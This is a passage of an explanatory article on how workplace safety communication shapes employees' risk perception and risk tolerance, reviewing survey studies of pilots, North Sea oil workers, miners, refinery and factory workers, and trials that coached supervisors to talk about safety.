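# How internal safety communication shapes employees' risk perception and risk tolerance

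## Seeing a risk and accepting it: the basic concepts

Internal safety communication is everything an organisation conveys to its staff about danger, through words or actions, and what staff report back. It includes induction courses, warning signs, supervisors' remarks at the start of a shift, notices sent out after an accident, and the way managers react to bad news. Researchers have studied it mostly in dangerous trades such as oil production, mining, construction, aviation and hospital care. In 2026 it also became a current issue at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

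Internal safety communication can change how employees judge a risk and whether they accept it. A worker who hears about a hazard may come to think it is larger or smaller than before, or may keep the same estimate but become more or less willing to tolerate it. Both changes look the same to an observer, who sees only whether the worker carries on with the job or stops.

### Perception and tolerance

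Risk perception is a person's judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. Risk tolerance is the amount of perceived risk a person will accept to reach a goal. In *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Hunter (2002) treated perception as mainly a matter of thinking and tolerance as closer to character. To perceive a risk accurately, a pilot has to judge both the situation and their own ability to cope with it. Cloud and poor visibility are very dangerous for a pilot qualified to fly only by sight, but much less so for an experienced instrument pilot in a suitable aircraft, so the two can rate the risk of the same weather differently and both be accurate.

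Tolerance depends partly on how much a person dislikes risk in general and partly on what the goal is worth. For example, Hunter cites a survey in which pilots said they would take more risks to get home for Thanksgiving or Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village.

On Hunter's definition, risk tolerance depends partly on how much a person values the goal, so safety communication can change tolerance as well as perception. A manager who makes a deadline seem more important raises the value of meeting it, and thereby the risk an employee will accept, even though the employee's character stays the same. If tolerance were purely a trait, no briefing would shift it much, and safety communication could work only on perception.

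Kumar and Bhattacharjee (2023), in *Application of wrapper based hybrid system for classification of risk tolerance*, list communication, supervision and management commitment among the factors that influence risk tolerance in Indian coal miners. Another factor on their list, the acceptance of wrong practices, shows how easily risk perception and risk tolerance are confused. Workers repeat an unsafe practice for so long that they come to regard it as usual, safe and normal. Those who think it is safe have misjudged the risk, whereas those who only think it is normal may have judged the risk correctly and come to accept it.

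### How researchers measure them

To measure risk perception, Hunter asked visitors to a government website for pilots to read short scenarios and rate the risk in each from 1 to 100. Seventeen of the scenarios described another pilot, such as one flying up a narrowing valley towards a mountain pass as the cloud comes down, or one taxiing out for take-off. For another 26, pilots rated the risk to themselves if they did the activity the next day. These included both flights and everyday activities such as climbing a ladder or riding a lift.

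Tolerance needed another method, because a rating of danger reveals nothing about what a person would do in the face of it. Hunter used three scored games. In one, the pilot picks an aircraft from a set of ten, knowing that one of them is defective. Each safe flight adds to the score, and the pilot then chooses among the aircraft that remain. The pilot can stop at any time and keep the points, or fly on and lose all the points from that round on meeting the defective machine. The apparent odds of meeting it worsen from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9 and so on. If every safe flight earns one point, a plan to make *n* flights has an expected score of *n*(10 − *n*)/10, which peaks at five flights. A pilot who regularly presses on to seven or eight is accepting risk that the points do not repay. (Hunter had in fact fixed in advance when the defective aircraft would turn up, so that bad luck would not cut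 some pilots short.)

In each of the other two games, pilots chose between a short route and a longer, safer one. In one game they could fly through a gap between two thunderstorms or around them, and in the other they could fly through a mountain pass in worsening weather or around the mountains. High scorers entered a draw for a satellite navigation receiver, which gave everyone some reason to take chances.

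The aircraft game comes closest to isolating tolerance because it shows pilots the odds. In the weather games, pilots who take the short route may be willing to accept the risk or may expect the weather to hold, and their choice alone does not show which. Hunter also conceded that a computer game lacks the real dangers of flight and that some pilots did not care about the prizes. Scores for perception and tolerance were only weakly related. Hunter took this as a sign that the two are distinct, though poor measures of tolerance could produce the same pattern.

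Other researchers have also relied on questionnaires to measure risk tolerance. Soraperra, Savadori and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Individual Risk Attitude, Safety Climate, and Affective Commitment*, give reasons to distrust such questionnaires. People may hide risky habits for fear of the consequences, or misremember them. An item such as "ignores the rules to save time" also describes breaking safety rules, so it can hardly explain why people break them.

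Soraperra and colleagues used choice tasks with building workers instead. In one task, the worker imagines operating a hydraulic press and repeatedly chooses between following all the safety procedures and skipping some, which saves time and earns more but may cause an accident. The risky option gets riskier with each choice. The point at which the worker switches to the safe option shows the most risk that worker will take, at least when the stakes are only those of a game.

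None of these scores measures calibration, the match between perceived risk and the risk that the best evidence supports. Judging whether a rating of 70 out of 100 is well calibrated requires a separate estimate of the risk, based on accident records, tests or, where the danger is new, expert judgment that may itself be unreliable.

### Four ways a message can act

At its simplest, a safety message describes what a hazard is, how often it hurts people and how badly. *An empirical analysis of safety behaviour*, a study of the maintenance and repair business in Indonesia, distinguishes the formal channels that bring this information to staff, such as written instructions, signs and toolbox talks (short safety discussions on the job), from informal ones, such as advice and chat among colleagues. Staff also need to pass warnings, doubts and error reports to those who make decisions, which is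 called upward communication. The dissertation *Speaking of safety* (2019) criticises existing measures of safety communication as narrow and one-sided, which is a reason to define the term broadly.

Information can raise or lower employees' perception of risk, depending on how they interpret it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, partly because of luck. Staff who hear of one may take it as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work.

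Staff also learn from a message what their managers value. Safety climate is employees' shared view of how much priority safety actually gets over other goals. *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* (Zohar and Luria, 2005) explains how this view forms. Workers face many policies, procedures and practices, some of them contradictory, and make sense of them by looking for the underlying pattern. Managers can reveal that pattern through how they consistently act when safety and speed conflict, but not through a single rule or speech. If they repeatedly ignore safety problems, or attend to them only when production allows, workers conclude that safety is a low priority and that speed will be rewarded.

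Supervisors strongly influence this because they praise and criticize workers daily, while pay rises and annual reviews come late and are uncertain. Zohar and Luria give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to disregard certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind schedule. That crew can develop its own safety climate even though the company's written rules haven't changed.

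Safety climate is employees' view of the organisation, which is easy to confuse with their view of the danger. Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), in *Safety Climate in Organizations*, distinguish it from risk appraisal, from a person's own attitude to safety, and from safety culture, the deeper assumptions and values that guide behaviour. A worker can believe both that the company takes safety very seriously and that the work is extremely dangerous.

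Beus et al. (2019) object that some safety climate questionnaires include perceptions of job risk and count a riskier job as a worse climate. Under that scoring, a well-run crew on a dangerous site lowers its employer's score by describing the work accurately.

Colleagues are another source, since people infer what is normal from messages and from what they see around them. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people do, and it influences us because a common practice is probably sensible. An injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of, and it influences us because we expect social reward or punishment. Each guides behaviour mainly when people are paying attention to it. Fugas, Melia and Silva (2011), in *The "is" and the "ought"*, applied the distinction to workplace safety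 and considered both kinds of norm among co-workers and supervisors.

Expressing disapproval of a risky practice can be less effective when the same message reveals that the practice is common. Suppose a manager puts up a notice complaining that half the crew skips the harness check. A reader who focuses on how many people skip it may conclude that the check is unnecessary, which is a change in risk perception, or that people here accept the risk, which is a change in risk tolerance.

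The last route concerns whether people can do anything about the danger. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, calls this perceived efficacy and splits it into self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the recommended step, and response efficacy, the belief that the step works. A worker may be sure that a respirator protects against the dust but also sure that nobody could wear one for a whole shift. *Information seeking and workplace safety*, a field study of 645 production workers at a manufacturing company, examined perceived risk and efficacy beliefs together.

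### An invented example

In this invented example, a job carries a 1.5% chance of a particular injury, whose severity is fixed so only its likelihood matters. A worker thinks the chance is 2% and will accept up to 1%. The worker carries on whenever the perceived chance is no higher than the accepted one, so here the worker stops. A manager then makes one of two remarks.

| What the worker hears | True chance | Perceived chance | Accepts up to | Choice |
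|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | Stops |
| "The controls are in place" | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1% | Carries on |
| "This must ship on Friday" | 1.5% | 2% | 3% | Carries on |

The job continues after either remark. After the remark about controls, the worker believes the danger is a third of its real size, and so runs a 1.5% risk that they would refuse if they knew its real size, because their personal limit is 1%. After the remark about Friday, the worker still overestimates the risk by half a percentage point, as before, but has agreed to accept more of it.

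The two cases therefore need different remedies. If someone tells the worker the true figure, the one who had trusted the controls stops, but the one with the Friday deadline carries on, with more reason than before, because 1.5% is further below the 3% limit than 2% was. To change that choice, somebody would have to move the deadline, make the job safer or give the decision to someone else. No measurement of the hazard can settle whether 3% is a reasonable limit, since that depends on what is shipping, who would get hurt and how free the worker was to refuse.

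Real remarks have less clear-cut effects than the ones in this example, and few people think about risk in exact percentages. "The controls are in place" misleads here only because the true chance stayed at 1.5%. If the controls had cut it to 0.5%, the same words would have made the worker's estimate more accurate. A worker may also take "this must ship on Friday" as a hint that somebody senior has looked into the danger and found it small, in which case perceived risk falls as well. Still, the example shows why researchers have to ask about both perception and tolerance. A survey that measures only one is hard to interpret, and surveys of workers do give conflicting results.

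### Why more fear is not the goal

Frightening workers to make them more careful can also mislead them. In the example, a scare that raised the perceived chance to 10% would stop the job whichever limit applied, but the 10% figure would be false, and a worker who believed it would turn down other work that was well worth doing. Hunter makes the same point about pilots, arguing that it is probably wrong simply to raise everyone's perception of risk and that the aim should be to make perceptions more accurate. Some people would then worry more and others less.

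Frightening people can also fail to make them avoid the danger. In Witte's extended parallel process model, a person who meets a frightening message first weighs the threat, meaning how severe and how likely the harm is. If the threat seems trivial or remote, the person ignores the message, so a warning does need to convey some threat. If the threat seems serious, the person then weighs efficacy, meaning whether they can avert the harm. People who think they can avert it try to control the danger. Otherwise, they control their fear by putting the subject out of mind, denying the risk or resenting the message as manipulation.

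The switch comes at what Witte calls the critical point, where perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. For someone with moderate confidence in the remedy, raising the perceived threat therefore helps up to that point and then backfires. Reassurance can fail in a similar way. After the Chernobyl reactor accident, authorities in several European countries told the public that their own reactors were safe. In Witte's reading, they tried to lower the sense of threat but neglected to explain what to do if an accident happened, which many people wanted to know.

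Witte's model should be applied with some caution because it compares two quantities that have no common unit and leaves each person to weigh them subjectively. It also grew out of messages to the public about health and environmental hazards, whereas employees have to consider their supervisor and wages as well.

### Why a change in attitude need not change behaviour

A briefing can change what people think without changing what they do. Trainers often judge a briefing by what people think at the end of it, and Witte counts changes in attitude, intention and behaviour all as acceptance of a message, so it is easy to treat one as good evidence of the others. In the invented example, the worker will accept a 3% chance because of the Friday deadline. Suppose a briefing raises the perceived chance from 2% to 2.8%. The worker is now more worried and would say so on a questionnaire, but behaves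 as before because 2.8% is still below the 3% threshold.

Acceptance of a message can also fluctuate, according to the textbook chapter *Fear Appeals*. The threat may seem high on some days and not on others, so a measurement on one day may not predict what people do later. Even a convinced worker may lack the equipment, time or authority to act, or may expect, as Zohar and Luria describe, that speed will be rewarded.

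Behaviour can also change without a change of mind. If a switch cuts a machine's power whenever the guard is open, even operators who think the guard is a nuisance will work with it closed.

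## Surveys of workers offshore, in mines, in refineries and on building sites

From 1990 on, researchers in Norway and Britain collected well over 3,000 questionnaires from North Sea oil workers, asking how safe they felt and what they thought of their platforms' managers. Torbjørn Rundmo led the work in Trondheim, and Rhona Flin and Kathryn Mearns were among its leaders in Aberdeen. Later researchers asked miners, refinery operators, factory workers and builders similar questions. The results of these later studies conflict on whether good safety communication is associated with higher or lower perceived risk.

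### Feeling safe on a North Sea platform

In 1990 Rundmo surveyed 915 workers from eight platforms and five companies, with a response rate of 92%. *Associations between safety and contingency measures and occupational accidents* (1994) reports substantial correlations among commitment to safety work, support from others, attitudes to safety measures, satisfaction with those measures, and the frequency of accidents. Satisfaction correlated with injury rates, which supports the idea that workers' opinions of safety arrangements reflect their quality.

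*Risk perception and safety in Norwegian offshore workers* reports a follow-up survey of 1,138 workers in 1994. Fewer felt at risk than in 1990, and they reported less job stress. Perceived risk correlated with organisational factors and with accidents, but the paper concludes that changing risk perception cannot improve safety. Employers should instead address whatever makes perceived risk, behaviour and safety vary. If a leaking valve makes a crew uneasy, for example, the employer should fix the valve rather than try to calm the crew with a talk.

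The data do not fully support that conclusion. Rundmo measured risk perception without trying to change it, so the surveys cannot show that a change would have no effect. The argument is also more convincing for a blowout, which most people on board can do little about, than for a fall that depends on whether the worker clips on a harness.

The British team designed a matching survey with Rundmo and gave it to 622 workers on six platforms. In *Risk Perceptions of Offshore Workers on UK Oil and Gas Platforms*, Fleming, Flin and colleagues (1998) examined what predicts perceived risk and also its accuracy, which most workplace surveys do not assess. They could check accuracy because offshore engineers calculate the likelihood of explosions, blowouts and other disasters. According to *Risk perception and safety in the UK offshore oil and gas industry*, the workers' relative feelings of safety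 about major hazards were in line with those calculations. *Risk scaling of construction jobs* also cites the 1998 study as evidence that workers perceive risks reasonably accurately.

This is some of the best evidence on calibration in these surveys, but agreement on relative risk is a fairly weak test of it. A worker can correctly rank an explosion as more threatening than a blowout and still think both are ten times rarer than they are.

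The British survey also found that organisational factors, such as managers' commitment to safety, had the greatest direct effect on perceived risk in its statistical model. Overall, the workers felt safe but were aware of the hazards around them. A person can do both at once, which is relevant to the disagreement among the later studies.

Another British survey, *Human and organizational factors in offshore safety*, analysed 722 questionnaires from 11 installations, covering attitudes to safety, feelings of safety and satisfaction with safety measures. Unsafe behaviour was the best predictor of the accidents and near misses that workers reported, and perceived pressure for production drove unsafe behaviour. Workers under pressure may have seen the risk and accepted more of it, like the invented worker with the Friday deadline, but they may also have stopped noticing hazards.

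Research on the North Sea mostly treats communication as one of several factors in safety. The University of Aberdeen's *Factoring the Human into Offshore Safety* describes a model that includes it alongside management commitment and supervisors' competence. Platforms that communicate well probably do other things well too, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between platforms is due to communication.

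### Studies in which perceived risk goes up

Later researchers measured communication more directly. Most report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when two measures have no linear relation. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.25, which is fairly typical of these studies, means they share about 6% of their variation.

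Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *What Influences Miners' Safety Risk Perception?*, tested a questionnaire at a Chinese gold mine and then gave a revised version to workers at a lead and zinc mine, where 362 returned valid answers. The questions on risk perception covered dangers from people, surroundings and equipment. The other questions covered the miners' knowledge, their trust in the organisation, its safety atmosphere (much the same as safety climate) and risk communication, meaning the exchange of information and opinions about risk.

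Knowledge, communication, trust and safety atmosphere were each associated with higher perceived risk. When Zhang and colleagues put all four in one regression, only knowledge and communication remained in the model. They report that knowledge explained 29.7% of the variation in risk perception, and they give 37.2% for communication. Since they rank knowledge first, the second figure is almost certainly the total for both, which means communication added about 7.5 percentage points. Trust and safety atmosphere seemed to affect risk perception indirectly, through knowledge and communication.

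Miners who report better communication also see more danger. Zhang and colleagues consider this an improvement because, they argue, better-informed miners perceive risk more accurately. But the survey did not test accuracy, because it compared the miners' answers only with each other and had no independent estimate of risk like the offshore engineers' calculations.

For *Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* (2020), Mazzetti, Valente and colleagues surveyed 278 construction workers in Italy before and after a 16-hour safety course, which consisted of eight hours of lectures, then practical classes and discussion. Before the course, workers who rated their company's safety climate higher also scored higher on risk perception (*r* = 0.24). Workers with higher risk perception scores reported slightly safer behaviour after the course (*r* = 0.17, or about 3% of the variation).

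This study's risk perception scale may not measure perceived risk. Its sample item asks workers whether they can manage the risk of accidents by themselves if mistakes or dangers arise. Agreeing shows confidence in handling danger, which Witte would call self-efficacy, but not how likely or severe the worker thinks the danger is. If the other five items are similar, workers in a better climate tended to feel more capable, but may not have felt more at risk.

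### A refinery study that measures perception and tolerance together

Few surveys measure both risk perception and risk tolerance. *Safety Climate and Its Relationship with Workers' Risk Perceptions and Risk Tolerances* (Saedi, Isa and colleagues, 2024) covers both, with answers from 81 front-line operators and technicians at two refineries in Malaysia. The more favourably workers rated the safety climate, the higher they scored on risk perception and the lower on risk tolerance. The path coefficients, which show how far one score moves with another in standard deviations, were 0.67 for perception and −0.52 for tolerance.

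The communication part of the climate questionnaire included questions about open discussion with supervisors and up-to-date safety information. This part alone correlated at 0.40 with risk perception but only −0.22 with risk tolerance. Safety priority, which includes whether management considers safety as important as production, correlated at −0.67 with tolerance. Being told about hazards seems to affect workers' risk perception more than their tolerance, which seems to depend on what they think management wants.

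That would fit Zohar and Luria's account of how workers infer priorities from conduct, but the result is partly due to overlap between the survey questions. One item on priorities asks whether the company can compromise on safety to increase production, and one on risk tolerance asks whether workers sometimes need to take risks to get the job done. Anyone who agrees with one is likely to agree with the other, whatever management does. Soraperra and colleagues object to risk questionnaires for the same reason.

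Saedi and colleagues also asked whether climate lowers tolerance by raising perception. To estimate this route, they multiplied the coefficient from climate to perception by the one from perception to tolerance:

0.669 × (−0.304) ≈ −0.203

The remaining direct link from climate to tolerance was −0.303, so roughly 40% of the total effect would run through perception. The sample of 81 workers makes this estimate very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect runs from −0.37 to +0.06, so the data are compatible with none of the effect running through perception.

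The survey found little risk tolerance to explain. The average score was 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, and nobody scored above 2.40. The refinery operators may have been that cautious, or they may have given the answers they thought were expected. The researchers handed out and collected the questionnaires in person, and the items asked operators whether they liked to skip steps or distract their colleagues.

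### Korean factories, where perceived risk goes down

Oah, Na and Moon (2018), in *The Influence of Safety Climate, Safety Leadership, Workload, and Accident Experiences*, surveyed 376 workers at 21 Korean factories. Workers who reported better safety communication perceived less risk (*r* = −0.25), as did those who reported a better overall safety climate (−0.33) and those whose supervisors praised safe work and took safety suggestions seriously (−0.40).

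The scale combined the judged chance of an accident with worry about getting hurt. Supervisors' safety leadership correlated at −0.29 with the judged chance and at −0.48 with worry. This report counts only the judged chance as risk perception, so the stronger correlation, with worry, concerns something slightly different. Workers whose supervisors show stronger safety leadership may think an injury is only a little less likely than their colleagues do, but worry about it a good deal less.

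Workload had the strongest correlation with perceived risk, at 0.47. Once Oah and colleagues controlled for workload, supervisors' leadership and recent accidents, safety climate was no longer statistically significantly related to either half of the scale. Climate may still matter, because it overlapped heavily with leadership (*r* = 0.66). If workers learn the company's priorities from their supervisor, controlling for leadership removes part of climate's effect.

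Oah and colleagues regard lower perceived risk as a success. They argue that constant fear of an accident tires people, narrows their attention and makes them hurry to finish. They also acknowledge that workers who face hazards every day can come to see them as less dangerous than they are. Lower perceived risk would then be a bad sign, but their questionnaire can't distinguish workers who have grown used to the danger from workers who face less of it.

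### How both directions can be right

| Study | Workers | Perceived risk where communication or climate is better | What the risk items ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 362 miners, China | Higher | Dangers from people, surroundings and equipment |
| Mazzetti and colleagues | 278 construction workers, Italy | Higher | Risks in building scenarios, including whether one can manage them |
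| Saedi and colleagues | 81 refinery workers, Malaysia | Higher | Awareness of injuries, odds of an accident, helpful conditions, careful decisions |
| Oah and colleagues | 376 factory workers, South Korea | Lower | Odds of an accident and worry about injury |

Much of the conflict comes from using "risk perception" for two different judgements. One is how many hazards a workplace contains, and the other is how likely those hazards are to hurt somebody given the precautions in force. Good safety management should raise the first judgement and, if the precautions work, lower the second.

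Suppose a workshop has ten hazards, each with a 1% chance of injuring a given worker in a year, or roughly 10% in all. The worker knows about four of them and so estimates the yearly risk at 4%. The company then trains its staff to recognise hazards and fits guards that cut the chance of injury from each hazard to 0.25%. The worker now recognises eight hazards and estimates the total risk at 2%, while the actual risk is about 2.5%.

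A questionnaire about noticing hazards would correctly show that perception had doubled, and one about the odds of injury would correctly show that it had halved. Calibration has also improved, since the worker used to underestimate the risk by 6 percentage points and is now off by half a point. If the company had fitted no guards and merely announced that they worked, the worker might still answer 2% while facing a 10% risk, so a survey of feelings could give the same result at both companies.

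The British offshore workers, who felt safe and knew the hazards, fit this explanation well, but the refinery study fits it less well. Saedi and colleagues based their questions partly on the Korean study, and both surveys include almost the same item, on whether the chances of being in an accident at the workplace are high, yet their overall scores point in opposite directions.

The other refinery items may account for that. They cover whether the worker is aware of injuries, thinks before doing anything risky and finds that conditions at the plant help to prevent risks. Workers who agree with the last item are praising the plant, and that item was the most closely tied to the overall score. The item on accidents also begins with "I know", so a conscientious worker may score higher by claiming to be well informed. An operator eager to give approved answers would rate the climate high, claim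 to be alert and deny any taste for risk, which is the pattern Saedi and colleagues found. In Korea the approved answers are less obvious, because a worker there who says accidents are likely seems to be complaining about the employer.

### Whether reassurance makes people careless

If a good safety climate makes workers feel safer, it might also make them less careful. Risk compensation is the idea that people who feel better protected take more chances and so lose some of the benefit. It follows from treating risk tolerance as a fixed limit. A worker who will accept a 1% risk and believes that new equipment has cut the risk to 0.2% can take more chances before reaching that limit.

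Hasanzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested this in a mixed-reality experiment in which people did a roofing task on a physical roof with a virtual drop around it. Participants took more risks when they were given more fall protection, for example by going closer to the edge. The danger was simulated, but the researchers could observe what people did, which none of the questionnaires allowed.

The roofing experiment varied equipment rather than messages, so it does not show whether words alone make workers bolder. The difference matters because extra risk-taking does more harm when nothing protects the worker. If a harness cuts the chance of injury on each trip to the roof's edge by 80%, and a roofer who wears it goes there twice as often, the total risk is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of what it was. If a supervisor's assurance alone led the roofer to go twice as often, the total risk would double. Empty reassurance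 could therefore be far worse than a real safeguard, even one that leads people to take more risks.

The surveys give little sign that a good safety climate makes workers reckless. In the refineries, a better climate went with less willingness to take risks. On the British platforms, perceived pressure for production drove unsafe behaviour. Good communication can also make workers more wary, because part of it tells them where the danger is. A supervisor who says that a machine guard works and must stay shut lowers the perceived risk of working with it closed and may raise the perceived risk of opening it.

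Whether safety communication comes from supervisors or co-workers may also matter. Lyu and Xi (2025), in *Understanding the effects of supervisory and coworker safety communication*, report on 359 construction workers on large Chinese projects. Communication with co-workers was more strongly related to safety behaviour than communication with supervisors, with standardised coefficients of 0.545 and 0.234 respectively. Work pressure weakened the relation for supervisors but not for co-workers. One possible reason is that when a supervisor talks about safety while pressing for speed, workers have to decide which to put first, a conflict that doesn't arise when a colleague warns them of a hazard.

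The comparison is weaker than the coefficients suggest. Talk among co-workers includes reminding colleagues about safety and correcting unsafe practices. These are already safe behaviours, so some of the stronger link may come from measuring much the same conduct twice. The study also does not show whether the talk changed how dangerous workers thought the work was or how willing they were to accept the danger. The psychological factors it examined were workers' confidence in their safety knowledge, their motivation and their sense of ownership of safety, and motivation had the largest role.

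### What workers think they can do about it

Perceived risk may have such mixed relations with behaviour because its effect depends on whether workers think they can do anything about the danger. Kevin Real's *Information seeking and workplace safety*, the study of 645 production workers, uses high and low values of perceived risk and efficacy to define four groups:

| | High efficacy | Low efficacy |
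|---|---|---|
| **High perceived risk** | Responsive: sees the danger and feels able to deal with it | Avoidant: sees the danger but feels unable to deal with it |
| **Low perceived risk** | Proactive: feels fairly safe and able to stay so | Indifferent: sees little danger and little to be done |

As in Witte's model, a sense of threat leads workers to protect themselves mainly when they also believe they can. Real applies this to seeking safety information too, since avoidant workers may prefer not to hear more about a danger they cannot escape. Proactive workers may take precautions without much fear, perhaps because they want to keep things as they are.

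The grouping helps make sense of the Korean argument about strain. Fear would probably wear avoidant workers down and make them hurry, whereas equally worried colleagues in the responsive group might slow down and ask for help. A survey that averages the two groups could show almost no relation between perceived risk and safe behaviour, even if risk perception strongly affected behaviour in both.

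In a related result from Rundmo's surveys, how strongly offshore workers reacted emotionally to a hazard depended on how controllable they thought it was. The Italian item about managing risk oneself may also be related, since it would put workers in the left-hand column of the table, whatever they thought of the odds.

A message can give workers efficacy only if the remedy exists. An avoidant crew working with a toxic solvent therefore needs a working extractor fan, or the authority to stop the job, more than another warning. Confidence can also be risky, because people can overrate their ability to control a hazard, and that mistake would appear as high efficacy on a questionnaire.

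### What the surveys cannot settle

Almost all these results come from workers' self-reports. A worker in a good mood may rate the supervisor, the odds of an accident and their own behaviour favourably, which would create correlations that have little to do with the workplace. *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments* (2003) found that some climate scales were also associated with official accident statistics. This strengthens the case that climate ratings reflect more than mood, but it doesn't show the same for ratings of perceived risk.

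Those who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Only a third of the workers approached for the British survey of 11 installations replied. In Korea, 21 of the 100 factories approached agreed to take part, and firms with safety problems to hide could easily decline. Personnel managers or safety officers handed out the forms in the Korean factories, so some workers may have wondered who would read their answers.

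Timing is also a problem. Most of the studies questioned each worker only once. Rundmo's surveys were four years apart, and much besides what managers say can change on a platform in that time. The Italian study had two rounds of questions but measured climate and perceived risk in the same round, so it can't show which came first. Its workers reported their behaviour as soon as the course ended, when they had had little chance to apply its lessons on site. The analysis adjusted for their age but not for how safely they had behaved before the course.

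Accidents could also explain a link between communication and perceived risk. In Korea, workers who had experienced or heard of an accident in the past year perceived more risk (*r* = 0.26). An accident is likely to make managers talk more about safety too, so communication and perceived risk would rise together even if workers ignored what managers said. In the Korean pattern, cause and effect could be reversed, since anxious workers may judge their supervisors more harshly. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change what supervisors say in some crews and leave comparable crews alone.

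## Trials that coached supervisors to talk about safety

Two research teams have run such comparisons. Pete Kines and colleagues (2010) coached foremen on Danish building sites. Zohar and Polachek gave feedback to supervisors at a company that makes steel and aluminium sections for large structures, and reported the results in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (2014).

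Both teams built on a method that Dov Zohar and others had tried in manufacturing, food processing and the armed forces. *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports three of the earlier studies. An interviewer approaches workers at random times and asks about their most recent conversation with their supervisor. The supervisor then sees a summary of the answers and tries to improve on it. Researchers ask the workers because they may not hear what the supervisor meant to convey. For example, a crew told to "be careful, but hurry up" can hear only "hurry up".

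### What workers learn from ordinary talk

Almost every company has a written policy that puts safety ahead of profit. But companies also have to make money, so departments may follow the policy only loosely, as Zohar and Polachek point out. Workers therefore learn little from the policy about what will earn them praise.

An invented example shows why workers learn more from what a supervisor does under pressure. Suppose half of all supervisors really put safety first. They all hand out the same policy, so a new worker who reads it should still think there is a 50% chance that their own supervisor does. Then a job runs late, and the supervisor stops it to replace a missing guard. If six in ten safety-first supervisors would do that, but only one in ten of the others, the chance that this supervisor puts safety first rises to about 86%. The worker would have learned much less from hearing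 the supervisor praise safety on a quiet day, when no work would be delayed.

This is why Zohar's climate questionnaires include items about conflicts between safety and other demands. *Measurement and Improvement of Safety Climate* (Zohar, 2024) lists items on whether the supervisor refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule, and whether the supervisor is strict about safety when the crew is tired or stressed.

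Supervisors reveal their priorities mostly through everyday remarks rather than talk about policy. In Zohar's (2014) examples, "Take a break if you're tired" signals that safety is the priority, and "This job must be completed on time" signals that speed is. Workers also notice what a supervisor leaves out. Because they hear such talk so often, they have many chances to check whether a new emphasis on safety is real.

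In Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, Zohar notes that working safely can be uncomfortable and take extra time and effort, so people who think the company really wants speed can rationally choose to work unsafely. These workers may know exactly how dangerous the job is, so Zohar's account is mainly about risk tolerance, although a supervisor who mentions a particular hazard can also change risk perception.

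### Foremen on Danish building sites

Kines and colleagues followed five work gangs at four sites run by two large companies. They coached the four foremen of two gangs and used the other three gangs, with one foreman each, as controls. They did not assign the gangs at random. The control foremen knew that researchers were recording what they talked about, but not that other foremen were being coached.

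*Improving construction site safety through safety communication of foremen*, published by the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes a trial in which foremen received eight coaching sessions, one every two weeks. The researchers took measurements for three to ten weeks before the coaching and again 8 and 16 weeks after it ended. Each week they asked workers individually what they had last discussed with their foreman and how important safety, quality and other topics had been. The foremen then learned what share of their conversations had included safety.

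The team carried out 1,693 of these interviews. At the start, foremen spoke to their workers several times a day, but workers recalled safety coming up in only 6–16% of these conversations. Safety talk then increased by a factor of 7.1 in one coached gang. If that gang began at 6%, it would have ended at about 43%. Across both coached gangs, safety talk increased by a factor of 4.6. According to EU-OSHA, the foremen did not talk less about production or quality.

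The researchers also walked round the sites every week and marked at least 100 details, such as a guard rail or a worker's protective equipment, as correct or incorrect. They made 22,077 observations over the trial. Between 70% and 87% were correct at the start, and the share then rose by 7% in one coached gang and 12% in the other. The control gangs showed no significant trend in talk, site safety or climate.

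The climate results were much weaker. Of the seven aspects of climate in the questionnaire, only attention to safety improved, and in only one of the two coached gangs. The trial therefore gives little support to the idea that talk makes sites safer by changing what workers think their foreman wants. Site safety improved in both coached gangs, even though talk increased significantly in only one when the researchers tested each gang separately.

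The site observations suggest another explanation. The largest gains were in railings and coverings (84%) and access ways (39%). A foreman who starts thinking more about safety can order a missing railing, which makes the site safer even if no worker's thinking changes.

With only five gangs, luck is also a serious possibility. There are ten ways to pick two gangs out of five, so if the researchers had chosen the gangs at random and coaching did nothing, the two coached gangs would still improve the most one time in ten. EU-OSHA concludes that better communication between managers and workers will always improve safety at any workplace, but a trial with four coached foremen is far too little evidence for that claim.

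Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022) later reanalysed the trial in *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies. They calculated that the control gangs did slightly better at follow-up, by 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08). Kines and Dyreborg worked on both the trial and the review, so they had no obvious reason to play down the trial's result. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because it seems to treat thousands of observations from five gangs as independent.

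The two results may be compatible, because Kines and colleagues looked at whether each gang improved over time, whereas the review compared the coached gangs with the controls. A coached gang that goes from 72% to 81% correct has improved but is still behind a control gang that stays at 85%. Dyreborg and colleagues also rate the trial at high risk of bias because the people scoring the sites knew which gangs had coaching and may have seen the improvement they hoped for.

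### Supervisors in a metalworking plant

The second trial was larger and better controlled. The plant had 364 manufacturing workers in 26 teams, and Zohar and Polachek used a random number generator to choose 13 supervisors for feedback and 13 as controls. (One of those chosen for feedback was about to retire and refused, so his team swapped places with a randomly chosen control team.)

Students phoned workers at random times during the working day until they had reached seven to nine in each team. They asked each worker how much importance the supervisor had seemed to give safety, speed and teamwork in their last conversation. Each topic had two questions, answered on a scale from 1 (low or none) to 3 (high). For example, the students asked whether the supervisor had made the worker feel that he cared about the worker's safety, and whether he had talked about timetables or pushing forward.

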